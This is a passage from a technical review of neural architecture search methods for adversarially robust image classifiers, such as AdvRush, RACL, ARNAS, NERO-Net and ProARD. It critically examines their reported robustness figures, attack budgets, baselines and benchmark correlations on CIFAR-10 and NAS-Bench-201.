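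Next they divided the 20 cells among three to five smaller networks and trained each one separately, for a number of epochs roughly proportional to its size. A small network of linear layers, trained for two epochs, combined the outputs. This ensemble reached 21.7% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points. The claimed robustness improvement of nearly 12% from random sampling and "simple ensembling" is the 11.8-point difference between this result and that of PC-DARTS. Replacing the searched cells with random ones accounts for 4.6 points, and combining several networks accounts for the other 7.2.

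The attack on the ensemble was sound in one important respect, because PGD treated the ensemble as a single network and passed gradients through the combining layers and every member at once. An attack on one member alone would have been much weaker. With ten random restarts, AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, lowered the ensemble's accuracy by only one more point.

But the ensemble's advantage depends on the choice of baseline. Its clean accuracy is 93.8%, more than three points below the searched networks' and about the same as ResNet-18's. ResNet-18 has 24.3% accuracy under the same attack, so the ensemble does no better than an ordinary hand-designed network. Its gain of nearly 12 points only makes up most of the DARTS family's original deficit against ResNet-18.

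### Whether ResNet-18's 24% is credible

An accuracy of 24% would mean that about 2,430 of the 10,000 test images survived ten PGD steps on a network with no adversarial training. Other teams found almost none. Mądry and colleagues report 3.5% under PGD for a wide residual network after standard training. Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, attacked published standard-trained networks with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. Their budget and step size were the same as those of Devaguptapu and colleagues, and they counted all the test images:

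| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, ten random starts | BIM, 10 steps | BIM, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 28.85% | 11.03% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| NSGA-Net, whole-network search | 96.27% | 35.08% | 9.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| NSGA-Net, largest cell-based version | 97.98% | 55.06% | 26.92% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

After a ten-step attack, WRN-28-10 classified only two of 10,000 images correctly. None of these networks is a ResNet-18, but a gap between 0% and 24% is hard to attribute to the choice of residual network. Too few attack steps cannot explain the gap either, because ResNet-18 still had 23.1% accuracy under AutoPGD with ten restarts.

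More likely, the attack had a smaller budget than intended. Software usually normalises an image before it enters the network, subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 this makes differences between pixel values about four times larger, so a change of 8/255 to the original pixels becomes about 32/255 at the first layer. If someone instead applies the 8/255 budget after normalisation, the attacker can change the original pixels by only about 2/255.

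Valentim and colleagues measured the effect by attacking the same networks in both ways. With the attack applied after normalisation, the three cell-based NSGA-Nets kept 8.4% to 12.7% accuracy after ten steps, instead of less than 0.2%. Devaguptapu and colleagues report a similar 11.1% for NSGA-Net. Their FGSM figure of 66.1% is also close to the 60.6% to 63.6% that Valentim and colleagues found. Devaguptapu and colleagues used *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), a library that expects pixel values between 0 and 1 and does not undo normalisation, so users have to build normalisation into the network themselves. This step would be easy to miss, but the similar figures don't prove that Devaguptapu and colleagues missed it.

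Their supplementary results also suggest a fault in the measurements. Devaguptapu and colleagues altered images using one network and tested them on another. Such transferred attacks are normally weaker than direct ones, yet they left ResNet-18 with 9.5% to 9.6% accuracy, compared with 24.3% under direct attack. The result was almost the same whichever of four networks had produced the images, even ResNet-18 itself, and was close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Something other than the attack seems to have damaged the images.

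If the smaller budget is the explanation, the table may still rank the networks correctly for changes of about 2/255, but at 8/255 their robust accuracies would barely differ.

### How NERO-Net evolves a network

The networks above came from searches for clean accuracy. NERO-Net (Valentim and colleagues, 2026) searches for resistance to attack but gives each candidate only standard training. Robustness measurements after standard training already exist for NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of small networks, but those networks all come from one narrow, cell-based search space. Valentim and colleagues wanted a wider space in which the number of layers, their type and most of their connections could vary.

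Each of five runs starts from the NSGA-Net that came from a whole-network search. In every generation, the method makes four mutated copies of the current best network. A mutation can add, copy or remove a layer, change a connection, or alter a setting such as the number of filters. Each copy trains on 43,000 images for ten minutes by default and thirty at most, and the method then measures its fitness on 3,500 held-out images. The best candidate becomes the parent of the next generation. After 100 generations, a run has evaluated 400 candidates in at most 200 hours of training.

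At first, fitness is simply clean accuracy. Once the average in a generation reaches 80%, the method switches permanently to

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C A}{C + \beta^2 A}, \qquad C = \frac{N_c}{N}, \qquad A = \frac{N_{\text{adv}}}{N_c}$$

where N is the number of images, N_c the number that the network classifies correctly before the attack, and N_adv the number of those that it still classifies correctly after FGSM. With β = 1, this is the harmonic robustness score. Valentim and colleagues set β to 4, which favours clean accuracy. The best network they found had C = 0.8749 and A = 0.3325 on the fitness images, so its fitness was 0.798. At those values, one point of clean accuracy is worth as much as 2.3 points of A. If A were only 0.10, one point of A would instead be worth almost five points of clean accuracy, so the formula still discourages candidates that FGSM defeats completely.

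Because A excludes images that the network misclassifies before any attack, it can be misleading. A network that labels every image a cat has 10% clean accuracy, but no attack can change its answer, so its A is 100%. Valentim and colleagues saw evolution move towards such networks in early experiments, and now penalise any network that gives the same answer for more than 90% of images.

The search does not completely separate the effect of structure from that of training settings, because each candidate also carries its own optimiser, learning rate and batch size, which mutate along with the layers. Valentim and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which changing only these settings measurably affected one architecture's accuracy under attack. In their final comparison, they avoid the problem by retraining the winner and the original NSGA-Net ten times each with identical settings.

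### NERO-Net's results with every image counted

After 350 epochs of standard training, NERO-Net had 93.5% clean accuracy and 47.9% accuracy under FGSM. After adversarial training with seven PGD steps, it had 40.4% under AutoAttack. Both figures under attack count only the images that the network first classified correctly, although the abstract calls the 40% "overall accuracy". Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images, which is what robust accuracy normally means:

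| Share of all test images | NSGA-Net, standard training | NERO-Net, standard training | NSGA-Net, adversarial training | NERO-Net, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.6% | 93.5% | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| FGSM | 38.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 50.5% |
| PGD-20 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| AutoAttack | not reported | not reported | 40.0% | 34.0% |

The search succeeded by the measure of its fitness formula. NERO-Net's accuracy under FGSM is 6.8 points higher than that of the network it evolved from, though its clean accuracy is 2.1 points lower. Under PGD-20, it classifies only about 12 of the 10,000 images correctly. Valentim and colleagues say it would be misleading to call the network robust at this stage. They give no AutoAttack figure before adversarial training, but given the PGD-20 result, it is almost certainly close to zero.

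In the table, NERO-Net scores 0.1% under PGD-20 after standard training, while the older NSGA-Net scores 43.1% after adversarial training. Adversarial training added 43 points to NSGA-Net's accuracy, compared with 0.1 points from 100 generations of evolution.

NERO-Net does not respond better to adversarial training either. It scores six points lower than NSGA-Net under AutoAttack, although it has 26.7 million parameters and NSGA-Net has 3.4 million. Valentim and colleagues suspect that the training recipe suits small networks better, but they did not test another. Their suspicion is plausible because the recipe uses the same learning-rate schedule as the RobNet study, in which WRN-28-10 performed well below its potential.

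The results are better under attacks that limit the ℓ2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. This limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. With adversarial training and a limit of 0.5, NERO-Net still correctly classified 71.0% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with 60.8% for NSGA-Net, under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Neither the search nor the adversarial training had used ℓ2 attacks, so this ten-point lead may be a real benefit of the architecture. But after standard training alone, NERO-Net's figure was only 8.7% under a 20-step ℓ2 attack.

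Another evolved network, DENSER, did somewhat better in the 2022 study by Valentim and colleagues. It correctly classified 18.1% of all test images under an ℓ2 attack with 50 steps and ten restarts, but none under the ℓ∞ attack. Its accuracy was still falling as the number of steps increased, from 30.8% after ten steps to 24.1% after 50 and 21.8% after 100, so the true figure is probably lower.

### Why one step can fail where several succeed

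FGSM can step over an adversarial example that lies well inside the budget. Suppose that t is the distance moved in FGSM's direction, from 0 to 8, and that the network's margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest other score) along this path is

$$m(t) = 1 - t + \tfrac{t^2}{8}$$

The network classifies the image correctly while the margin m is positive. The margin starts at 1 and initially falls by 1 for each unit moved, so a straight-line forecast gives −7 at the edge of the budget, t = 8. But the curve bends back up and the margin there is 1 again, so FGSM, which moves directly to that point, fails. PGD moves 2 units at a time and succeeds on its first step, because m(2) = −0.5. In a real CIFAR-10 image, the attacker can change 3,072 values at once, and the best direction for each can reverse as the others move. Unlike FGSM, PGD can follow these changes.

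A network can therefore do well under FGSM either because its loss is nearly flat throughout the perturbation budget, which makes it robust, or because its loss curves so sharply that FGSM misses the adversarial examples that exist. The FGSM score is the same in both cases, so a search that selects on it does not favor the robust network.

In the 2022 study, repeating FGSM from ten random starting points cut the accuracy of the largest cell-based NSGA-Net from 55.1% to 26.9%, and that of the network from which NERO-Net evolved from 35.1% to 9.3%. Each attempt still used only one step. The starting point would matter little if the loss were close to linear, so these drops suggest that the loss is curved.

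NERO-Net's weakness resembles that of networks trained on FGSM images. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network this way, and it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images and 90.3% of unaltered images, but 0.0% of PGD images.

Valentim and colleagues are right that PGD at the full budget would be too strong to guide evolution. A candidate with A = 0.0013, NERO-Net's own result under PGD-20, would have a fitness of about 0.02, and nearly every other candidate would score about the same. But a search could also weaken the attack by keeping ten steps and shrinking the budget, rather than by reducing the number of steps. The 2022 study applied its attack after normalisation, and so at about a quarter of the usual budget. Ten steps then left the four NSGA-Nets with between 2.7% and 12.7% accuracy, enough of a spread to rank candidates.

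The attack would also add little computation. Ten steps on 3,500 fitness images take at most 35,000 gradient computations, fewer than one pass through the 43,000 training images. Many candidates already train for about 50 passes. Selecting on such an attack would at least favour networks that resist several steps with small perturbations, but it is unknown whether they would also resist perturbations of 8/255.

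## Search methods that optimise for adversarial training

After adversarial training, NERO-Net was less robust than the network it had evolved from. Its search had never tested how candidates respond to such training. Three other methods, AdvRush, RACL and ARNAS, search for a network that will do well after adversarial training. All three build on DARTS, a gradient-based search method.

### How DARTS chooses operations

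DARTS builds a network from normal cells, which preserve the size of the feature maps, and reduction cells, which halve their height and width. Each connection in a cell can hold one of eight operations: two sizes of separable convolution, two of dilated convolution (whose filter skips pixels to cover a wider area), two kinds of pooling, a skip connection, or nothing. DARTS starts with a supernet in which every connection (i, j) computes all the candidates and mixes their outputs:

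$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\big)}{\sum_{o'} \exp\big(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\big)}\; o(x)$$

The numbers α are the architecture parameters. The fraction, called a softmax, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Because these weights change smoothly with α, gradient descent can adjust them in the same way as the network's ordinary weights ω. The search solves two nested problems:

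$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \omega^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\omega} L_{\text{train}}(\omega, \alpha)$$

Finding the best ω for every value of α would take too long, so DARTS alternates between updating ω on one half of the training images and updating α on the other half.

At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest α on each connection and discards the rest. If three operations have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first takes over the whole connection. The search usually runs on eight cells, and researchers then build a 20-cell network from the result and train it from scratch. The final network can therefore behave quite differently from the supernet. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (Ou, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a search in which the validation loss fell smoothly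 but the resulting networks tested poorly.

### AdvRush: a penalty on curvature

Mok and colleagues designed AdvRush to favour networks whose loss changes smoothly around each image. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Mok and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that the worst-case loss grows with the largest eigenvalue of H. The theorem assumes that the networks being compared have the same clean loss and that the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature.

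For a CIFAR-10 image, H has more than nine million entries, so AdvRush estimates curvature by comparing the gradients at two points:

$$L_\lambda = \big\| \nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x) \big\|, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x)}{\|\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x)\|}$$

The search then chooses α to minimise L_val + γL_λ, with γ = 0.01 and h = 1.5. It runs for 50 epochs without the penalty and then 10 with it, because the curvature of an untrained supernet is not very informative.

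The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is constant, so a network with a steep but linear loss would not be penalised, even though a small change to the input could make it misclassify. Searching for smoothness also does not replace adversarial training. After standard training, the AdvRush network had 55.9% accuracy under FGSM, but Mok and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained this way have almost no accuracy under PGD.

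### RACL: a bound on the Lipschitz constant

Dong, Li and colleagues introduced RACL in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (2020). It limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le K\,\|x' - x\|$$

holds for every pair of images. A small K means that a small change to the image can only slightly change the output. For a convolution, K is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the most by which it can stretch any input. Ou and colleagues explain that RACL estimates this norm by power iteration, which applies the matrix repeatedly until the most stretched direction dominates.

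The architecture parameters enter through the mixture. If p_o is the softmax weight of operation o and K_o its Lipschitz constant, the constant of a mixed connection satisfies

$$K^{(i,j)} \le \sum_o p_o^{(i,j)} K_o$$

A skip connection has K_o = 1 and an absent connection has K_o = 0, so shifting weight between operations changes the bound. In outline, RACL minimises the validation loss while keeping the whole network's bound, K(α), near a chosen target.

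Such bounds are loose because the constants of successive layers multiply. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 3,300, even if no real image is stretched by close to 1.5 times at every layer. A smaller bound therefore does not necessarily mean higher robust accuracy.

### ARNAS: two kinds of cell and two losses

Ou and colleagues object that curvature and Lipschitz constants measure robustness only indirectly. Their method attacks the images during the search and uses the resulting loss. The first version was DSARA. The 2024 version, ARNAS, makes two changes to DARTS.

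It replaces the single normal cell with two, one used before the second reduction cell and one after it. It also doubles the number of filters only at the first reduction cell, rather than at both as is usual. In four repeated searches, Ou and colleagues found that the earlier cells mostly used separable convolutions and the later ones mostly dilated convolutions.

Second, ARNAS updates α with a combination of two gradients: g_c from the loss on clean images and g_a from the loss on attacked images, scaled by 0.1. It recalculates the weight w at every step:

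$$w = \arg\min_{0 \le w \le 1} \big\| w\,g_c + (1-w)\,g_a \big\|^2 = \max\!\left(\min\!\left(\frac{(g_a - g_c)^{\top} g_a}{\|g_c - g_a\|^2},\, 1\right),\, 0\right)$$

Suppose g_c = (2, 0) and g_a = (−1, 1). Their sum, (1, 1), is at right angles to g_a, so a small step against the sum lowers the clean loss but leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. The formula gives w = 0.4 and a combined gradient of (0.2, 0.6), and a step against this gradient lowers both losses at the same rate. When no direction lowers both losses, the combined gradient is zero and α does not change.

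The DSARA experiments tested the two changes separately and together. These are the accuracies under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, after full adversarial training of each network found:

| | Search on adversarial loss only | Both losses in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual DARTS cells and filters** | 53.98% | 51.82% |
| **Two kinds of cell, new filter numbers** | 53.99% | 55.87% |

The new cells and filters added nothing with the first search strategy and four points with the second. Using both losses lowered accuracy by two points with the usual cells and raised it by two with the new ones. The changes may help only in combination, but each figure seems to come from a single search, so a two-point difference could also be ordinary variation between searches.

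It is also unclear which search produced the final network. ARNAS and DSARA report identical results on CIFAR-10, to the last decimal place, but their searches differed. The DSARA search ran for 30 epochs in two stages with a perturbation budget of 2/255, and the ARNAS search ran for 50 epochs in one stage with a budget of 8/255. The single-stage approach had tested poorly in 2022.

Mok and colleagues had also tried adversarial losses in the search, with the opposite result. Their six networks reached 46.2% to 48.8% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 53.1% for AdvRush. Those networks had 2.1 to 3.0 million parameters and AdvRush has 4.2 million, so size may explain part of the gap.

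### Results at about four million parameters

Mok and colleagues and Ou and colleagues both used seven-step PGD training for 200 epochs. Their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 are:

| Network | How designers chose it | Parameters (millions) | Mok and colleagues | Ou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | by hand | 11.2 | 43.22% | 43.22% |
| DenseNet-121 | by hand | 7.0 | 47.46% | 47.46% |
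| DARTS | search for clean accuracy | 3.3 | 46.79% | 46.79% |
| P-DARTS | search for clean accuracy | 3.4 | 48.52% | 48.52% |
| RobNet-free | search for robustness | 5.6 | 48.56% | 48.56% |
| RACL | search for robustness | 3.6 | 47.64% | 48.59% |
| AdvRush | search for robustness | 4.2 | 50.05% | 49.28% |
| ARNAS | search for robustness | 4.5 | not tested | 52.66% |

The first five rows are identical, so Ou and colleagues evidently reused the earlier measurements. They therefore do not independently confirm RobNet-free's reduced lead over DenseNet-121, which comes from Mok and colleagues' experiments.

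The 50.04% reported in AdvRush's abstract is 6.8 points above ResNet-18, 2.6 above DenseNet-121 and 1.5 above both P-DARTS and RobNet-free. Mok and colleagues claim a 3.04% improvement over RobNet-free, which appears to be a relative figure. The comparison with ResNet-18 exaggerates AdvRush's advantage, because it uses the training schedule that lowered the baselines' accuracy in the RobNet study. ResNet-18 had 45.5% accuracy under PGD-100 with that schedule but 51.5% with the recipe of Ning and colleagues, which is 1.3 points below AdvRush's 52.8%. AdvRush might also improve with that recipe.

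P-DARTS is a more informative baseline for AdvRush and RACL, since it comes from essentially the same search space and nobody selected it for robustness. RACL is 0.9 points less robust than P-DARTS in one column and 0.1 points more robust in the other. AdvRush leads P-DARTS by 1.5 points in its designers' experiments and by 0.8 in the later table. Mok and colleagues also ran their search with four other values of γ, and the published network was the best of the five. The five averaged 49.5% under AutoAttack, about one point above P-DARTS.

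ARNAS has the largest margin, 4.1 points over P-DARTS, but it needs 1.27 billion operations per image, compared with 0.67 billion for AdvRush. Ou and colleagues attribute the difference in operations to the numbers of filters. Feature maps are larger early in the network, so a filter there takes more computation for the same number of parameters.

Results on other datasets are harder to interpret. On SVHN, AdvRush reached 91.1% under PGD-20 and P-DARTS 89.6%, whereas two other teams measured about 56% for RobNet-free. A difference this large could mean that the attack failed on AdvRush and P-DARTS. Mok and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps, but extra steps do not help an attack whose gradients are misleading. They did not run AutoAttack on SVHN. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy under PGD-20 was 17.6% for DSARA and 21.5% for ARNAS, both below the 24.8% of WRN-34-12. Under the weaker FGSM attack,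 ARNAS did far better than WRN-34-12, with 50.0% against 27.8%.

### The retest at 33 million parameters

Huang and colleagues enlarged AdvRush and RACL for the same retest in which RobNet-large-v2 lost to WRN-28-10. They repeated each normal cell seven times and widened the first to 96 channels for AdvRush and 104 for RACL. This made the networks eight to nine times their original size. All three networks below had the same TRADES training, and the results are averages over three runs:

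| Network | Parameters (millions) | PGD-20 | CW-40 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 55.90% | 53.15% | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| AdvRush | 32.6 | 56.99% | 53.27% | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RACL | 32.5 | 55.98% | 53.22% | 51.37% | 25.65% |

AdvRush keeps a 1.2-point lead over WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The standard deviations across runs were 0.1 points for AdvRush and 0.3 for WRN-28-10, so the lead is unlikely to come from random variation between training runs. But it is only 0.1 points under CW-40, and it disappears on CIFAR-100.

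RACL scores 0.3 points lower than WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but this difference is no larger than the variation between runs of WRN-28-10. RACL scores 0.4 points higher on CIFAR-100, and that difference is more likely to be real because each network's standard deviation was only 0.1 points. Both differences are small, so the two networks are about equally robust in practice.

These results do not overturn the original claims about small networks, because neither design was made for this size. They also cannot show that the curvature penalty caused AdvRush's lead, because Huang and colleagues did not enlarge P-DARTS, which might have beaten WRN-28-10 too. ARNAS appeared after the retest, so its margin has not been checked in a comparable way.

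### What the search costs

Neither Mok and colleagues nor Ou and colleagues report search time in GPU-days, but their settings are enough to estimate it relative to the final training. The unit used here is one forward and backward pass for one image. Final training runs for 200 epochs on 50,000 images, and each image takes seven passes per epoch for the attack and one for the weight update, which makes 80 million passes in total.

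AdvRush's search uses each of the 50,000 images once per epoch, to update either ω or α. Its 60 epochs therefore take at least 3 million passes, plus a smaller number for the penalty. ARNAS needs eight passes for each image that updates ω and nine for each that updates α, because it computes both a clean and an adversarial gradient. With 25,000 images in each half of the data, its 50 epochs take at least 21 million passes.

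If every pass took the same time, each GPU-day of final training would correspond to at least 0.04 GPU-days of search for AdvRush and 0.27 for ARNAS. This conversion is rough because the supernet computes every candidate operation, which slows each pass, but has fewer cells and channels than the final network, which speeds it up. By the same count, finetuning RobNet's 1,000 sampled sub-networks for three epochs each took as much computation as 15 final training runs. In AdvRush and ARNAS, most of the computation has moved from the search to training the selected network.

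### One training run for many networks

That remaining cost recurs whenever someone needs a network of a different size, for instance for a phone and then for a camera. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, train one large network from which users can extract many smaller ones without retraining. Each of its five stages can have one of three depths, and each layer can have one of three widths and one of three expansion factors, which set the number of channels inside a block. The number of possible networks is

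$$(9^2 + 9^3 + 9^4)^5 \approx 2 \times 10^{19}$$

ProARD first trains the largest version with TRADES for 300 epochs. This version becomes the teacher T for smaller students S, which share its weights. For each image, an attack finds the change δ that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's, and training then minimises

$$(1-\mu)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x), T(x)\big) + \mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta), T(x)\big)$$

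KL measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities, and μ controls the balance between clean and attacked images. The student therefore learns to match the teacher's output for the clean image even when its own input is the attacked version.

When training sampled students of every size from the start, the most accurate student was 13 points less accurate on clean images than a separately trained ResNet-50. ProARD instead varies only the width for 120 epochs, then width and depth for another 120, then all three size dimensions. This raised the best clean accuracy by 13 points and the best robust accuracy by 14.

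To choose a student, Mousavi and colleagues measured the accuracy of 2,000 candidates and trained a small network to predict accuracy from a student's design. An evolutionary search then used these predictions to find accurate students within a FLOPs limit. The predictions were typically off by about 0.7 points, so the search cannot reliably rank students whose accuracies differ by less than that.

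Mousavi and colleagues report that ProARD cut the total computation for 50 devices by a factor of 60, compared with training each student separately by the same distillation method. This would mean ProARD used less computation than one separate run, which is surprising for a procedure that trains for 660 epochs. The comparison may count training a new teacher for every device. The reduction grows with the number of networks needed, and there may be none for someone who needs only one.

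The selected ProARD students roughly matched separately distilled ones under PGD-20. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet student scored 54.2%, compared with 52.6% for its separately distilled counterpart, and the MobileNet student scored 50.9%, compared with 50.5%. On CIFAR-100, both ProARD students scored lower than their counterparts, by 0.6 and 0.9 points. The ProARD students also had 6% to 25% more parameters, and there are no AutoAttack results for them.

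*LRNAS*, by Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), is a differentiable search for a single small network. It estimates how much each component of the search space contributes, then greedily adds the most useful ones while keeping the network small. A smaller network needs fewer computing resources to run and to train adversarially.

### The missing random network

To show that a search works, researchers need to compare its result with networks drawn at random from the same search space. Human designers filled the DARTS space with operations and connection patterns that work well. If a typical network in that space is already robust, a searched network can beat ResNet-18 even when the search contributed nothing.

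The comparisons by Mok et al., Ou et al. and Huang et al., which together cover AdvRush, RACL and ARNAS, include no such random network. ProARD comes closest, as it plots randomly chosen students and the random first generation of its evolutionary search. The final generation was better than the first at the same FLOPs, although this is based on the predictor's own estimates.

For the DARTS space, the nearest substitutes are DARTS and P-DARTS. Neither method searches for robustness, yet the accuracies of their networks under AutoAttack differ by 1.7 points, which is more than AdvRush's lead over P-DARTS. Chance alone could produce a lead of that size. If the robust accuracies of random networks were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten would be 1.5 points above the mean on average.

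A fair test would draw perhaps ten random networks with about the same parameter count and FLOPs as the searched one, and give them all the same adversarial training. Comparing the searched network with their average would show how much the search improves on a typical design, and comparing it with the best of them, chosen on held-out images, would show whether the search does better than trying ten designs. Training ten networks takes about 800 million passes, nearly 40 times the minimum for the ARNAS search, which may be why researchers omit this test.

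## One search space trained with and without adversarial training

For most search spaces, a fair comparison with random networks takes too much compute. NAS-Bench-201 is an exception because it has only 6,466 distinct networks, few enough for researchers to train them all. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, had to judge about 270 million designs from a sample of 1,000.

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked these networks after standard training. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained all of them adversarially before attacking them. Comparing the two datasets shows how much robust accuracy depends on the network and how much on the training.

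### The networks and the two datasets

Each network repeats a single cell inside a fixed skeleton. The cell has four nodes, with six edges joining each node to every later one. Each edge holds one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection, or "zeroize", which passes nothing on. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, but many compute the same function. For example, if zeroize cuts a node off from the output, the operations leading to that node have no effect on the result.

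Jung and colleagues used weights that came with NAS-Bench-201. Wu and colleagues trained each network for 50 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.0001, against a seven-step PGD attack with a step size of 2/255 and the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They used three random seeds on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. The roughly 58,000 training runs took about 107,000 GPU-hours, or just under two GPU-hours each.

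They then tested the networks with FGSM and PGD-20 at budgets of 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255. Both datasets include FGSM and PGD at these two budgets, so those results are comparable, but averages over different sets of attacks or budgets are not. The two sets of weights also come from training recipes that differ in more than adversarial training.

Wu and colleagues normalised the images before the attack. The same order of steps cut the true budget to about a quarter in the NSGA-Net experiments, but the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that they measured the budget in original pixel values. Their most robust network has 79.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% under PGD-20 at 8/255, close to the 78.4% and 45.6% of ResNet-18 in the RobNet study. Training and testing with a budget of only 2/255 should have made both figures much higher.

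### From the worst network to the best

The worst networks are the same under either kind of training. If all three edges into a cell's output node use the zeroize operation, the cell outputs only zeros and the network predicts the same class for every image, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% with or without an attack.

Wu and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy under FGSM and PGD at the two budgets. The highest average was about 30% after standard training and about 60% after adversarial training. The network that reached 60% averaged at most about 30% after standard training, so adversarial training added at least about 30 points.

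Wu and colleagues show the median network's accuracy in box plots without printing the numbers, but their other results allow a rough estimate. They describe a range of about 40% to 70% accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10, and the top of that range matches their best network at 3/255. Two of their weak networks have 28.6% and 49.2% accuracy under FGSM at 3/255, and 21.3% and 33.0% under PGD at 8/255. Interpolating between these two networks puts the bottom of the range at about 28% under PGD at 8/255.

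The median network should therefore fall between 28% and 48% after adversarial training. After standard training, it probably has close to zero accuracy under the same attack, as WRN-28-10 and the NSGA-Nets did. On these assumptions, adversarial training adds at least 28 points to the median network, and a perfect search could add at most 20 more. If the median is higher in that range, adversarial training adds more and search can add less.

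Part of the gain search can bring also comes from network size. In the ten most robust networks, most edges hold a 3×3 convolution, the operation with the most parameters and arithmetic. Edge 4 is the exception and usually holds a skip connection.

Wu and colleagues also grouped the networks by their number of zeroize edges and reported the most robust one in each group:

| Zeroize edges | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 at 8/255 |
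|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% |

Guo and colleagues concluded that denser cells are more robust. In NAS-Bench-201, the best cell with two of its six edges empty is only 1.2 points less robust than the best full cell, and the large drop comes with the fourth empty edge. Even these differences may overstate the effect of density, because fewer designs have many empty edges, which leaves fewer chances of finding a good one.

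### Which measurements predict robustness after adversarial training

Adversarial training is expensive, so a search would benefit from a cheaper measurement that ranks networks in the same order. Wu and colleagues compared the rankings in the two datasets with Spearman's rank correlation. For n networks without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between network i's positions in the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Rearranging the formula gives the typical displacement, the root mean square of dᵢ:

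$$d_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)(n^2-1)}{6}}$$

With 6,466 networks, two unrelated rankings would differ by about 2,640 places. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where each row compares one measurement with accuracy under PGD at 8/255 after adversarial training:

| Measurement | Rank correlation | Typical displacement (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 | 320 |
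| Clean accuracy after standard training | 0.970 | 460 |
| FGSM at 8/255 after standard training | 0.937 | 660 |
| PGD at 8/255 after standard training | 0.382 | 2,080 |

A network's accuracy under PGD after standard training is a poor predictor of its accuracy under PGD after adversarial training, and clean accuracy is a much better one. Someone who plans to use adversarial training would therefore do better to search for networks with high clean accuracy than for networks that resist PGD without adversarial training. P-DARTS, which was found by searching for clean accuracy, fits this pattern.

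The low correlation for PGD may come from the large perturbation budget. If nearly all working networks have close to zero accuracy at 8/255 after standard training, a few images determine their order. A network that always gives the same answer would also rank above them, because its accuracy stays at 10%. The other correlations support this explanation. After standard training, accuracy under PGD correlates at only 0.322 with clean accuracy and 0.487 with accuracy under FGSM, even though all three are measured on the same weights. PGD with a smaller budget might rank the networks better, but the published correlations cover only 8/255.

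FGSM's correlation of 0.937 partly supports NERO-Net's use of it to choose between candidates. But clean accuracy does better still and needs no attack.

These correlations cover the whole search space, including many poor networks that any measurement would rank near the bottom, but a search depends on ranking the best networks correctly. Wu and colleagues found that after adversarial training, the clean and robust rankings agree well among the weaker networks and less well among the stronger ones. Even with a correlation of 0.970, a network's rank typically shifts by 460 places, which is enough to move the best network out of the top 5%.

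The ranking also seems to reflect a network's general quality more than any specific resistance to attack. Wu and colleagues tested the adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. For 14 of the 15, the correlation between accuracy at the highest severity and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was at least 0.91. For the other, reduced contrast, it was −0.57. This result contradicts Wu and colleagues' conclusion that searching their dataset can guarantee robustness to such corruptions.

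### Equal parameter counts and double the robustness

Jung and colleagues report that networks with the same parameter count range from 20% to 41% in mean robust accuracy. Changing a network's layout could therefore double its robustness without adding parameters.

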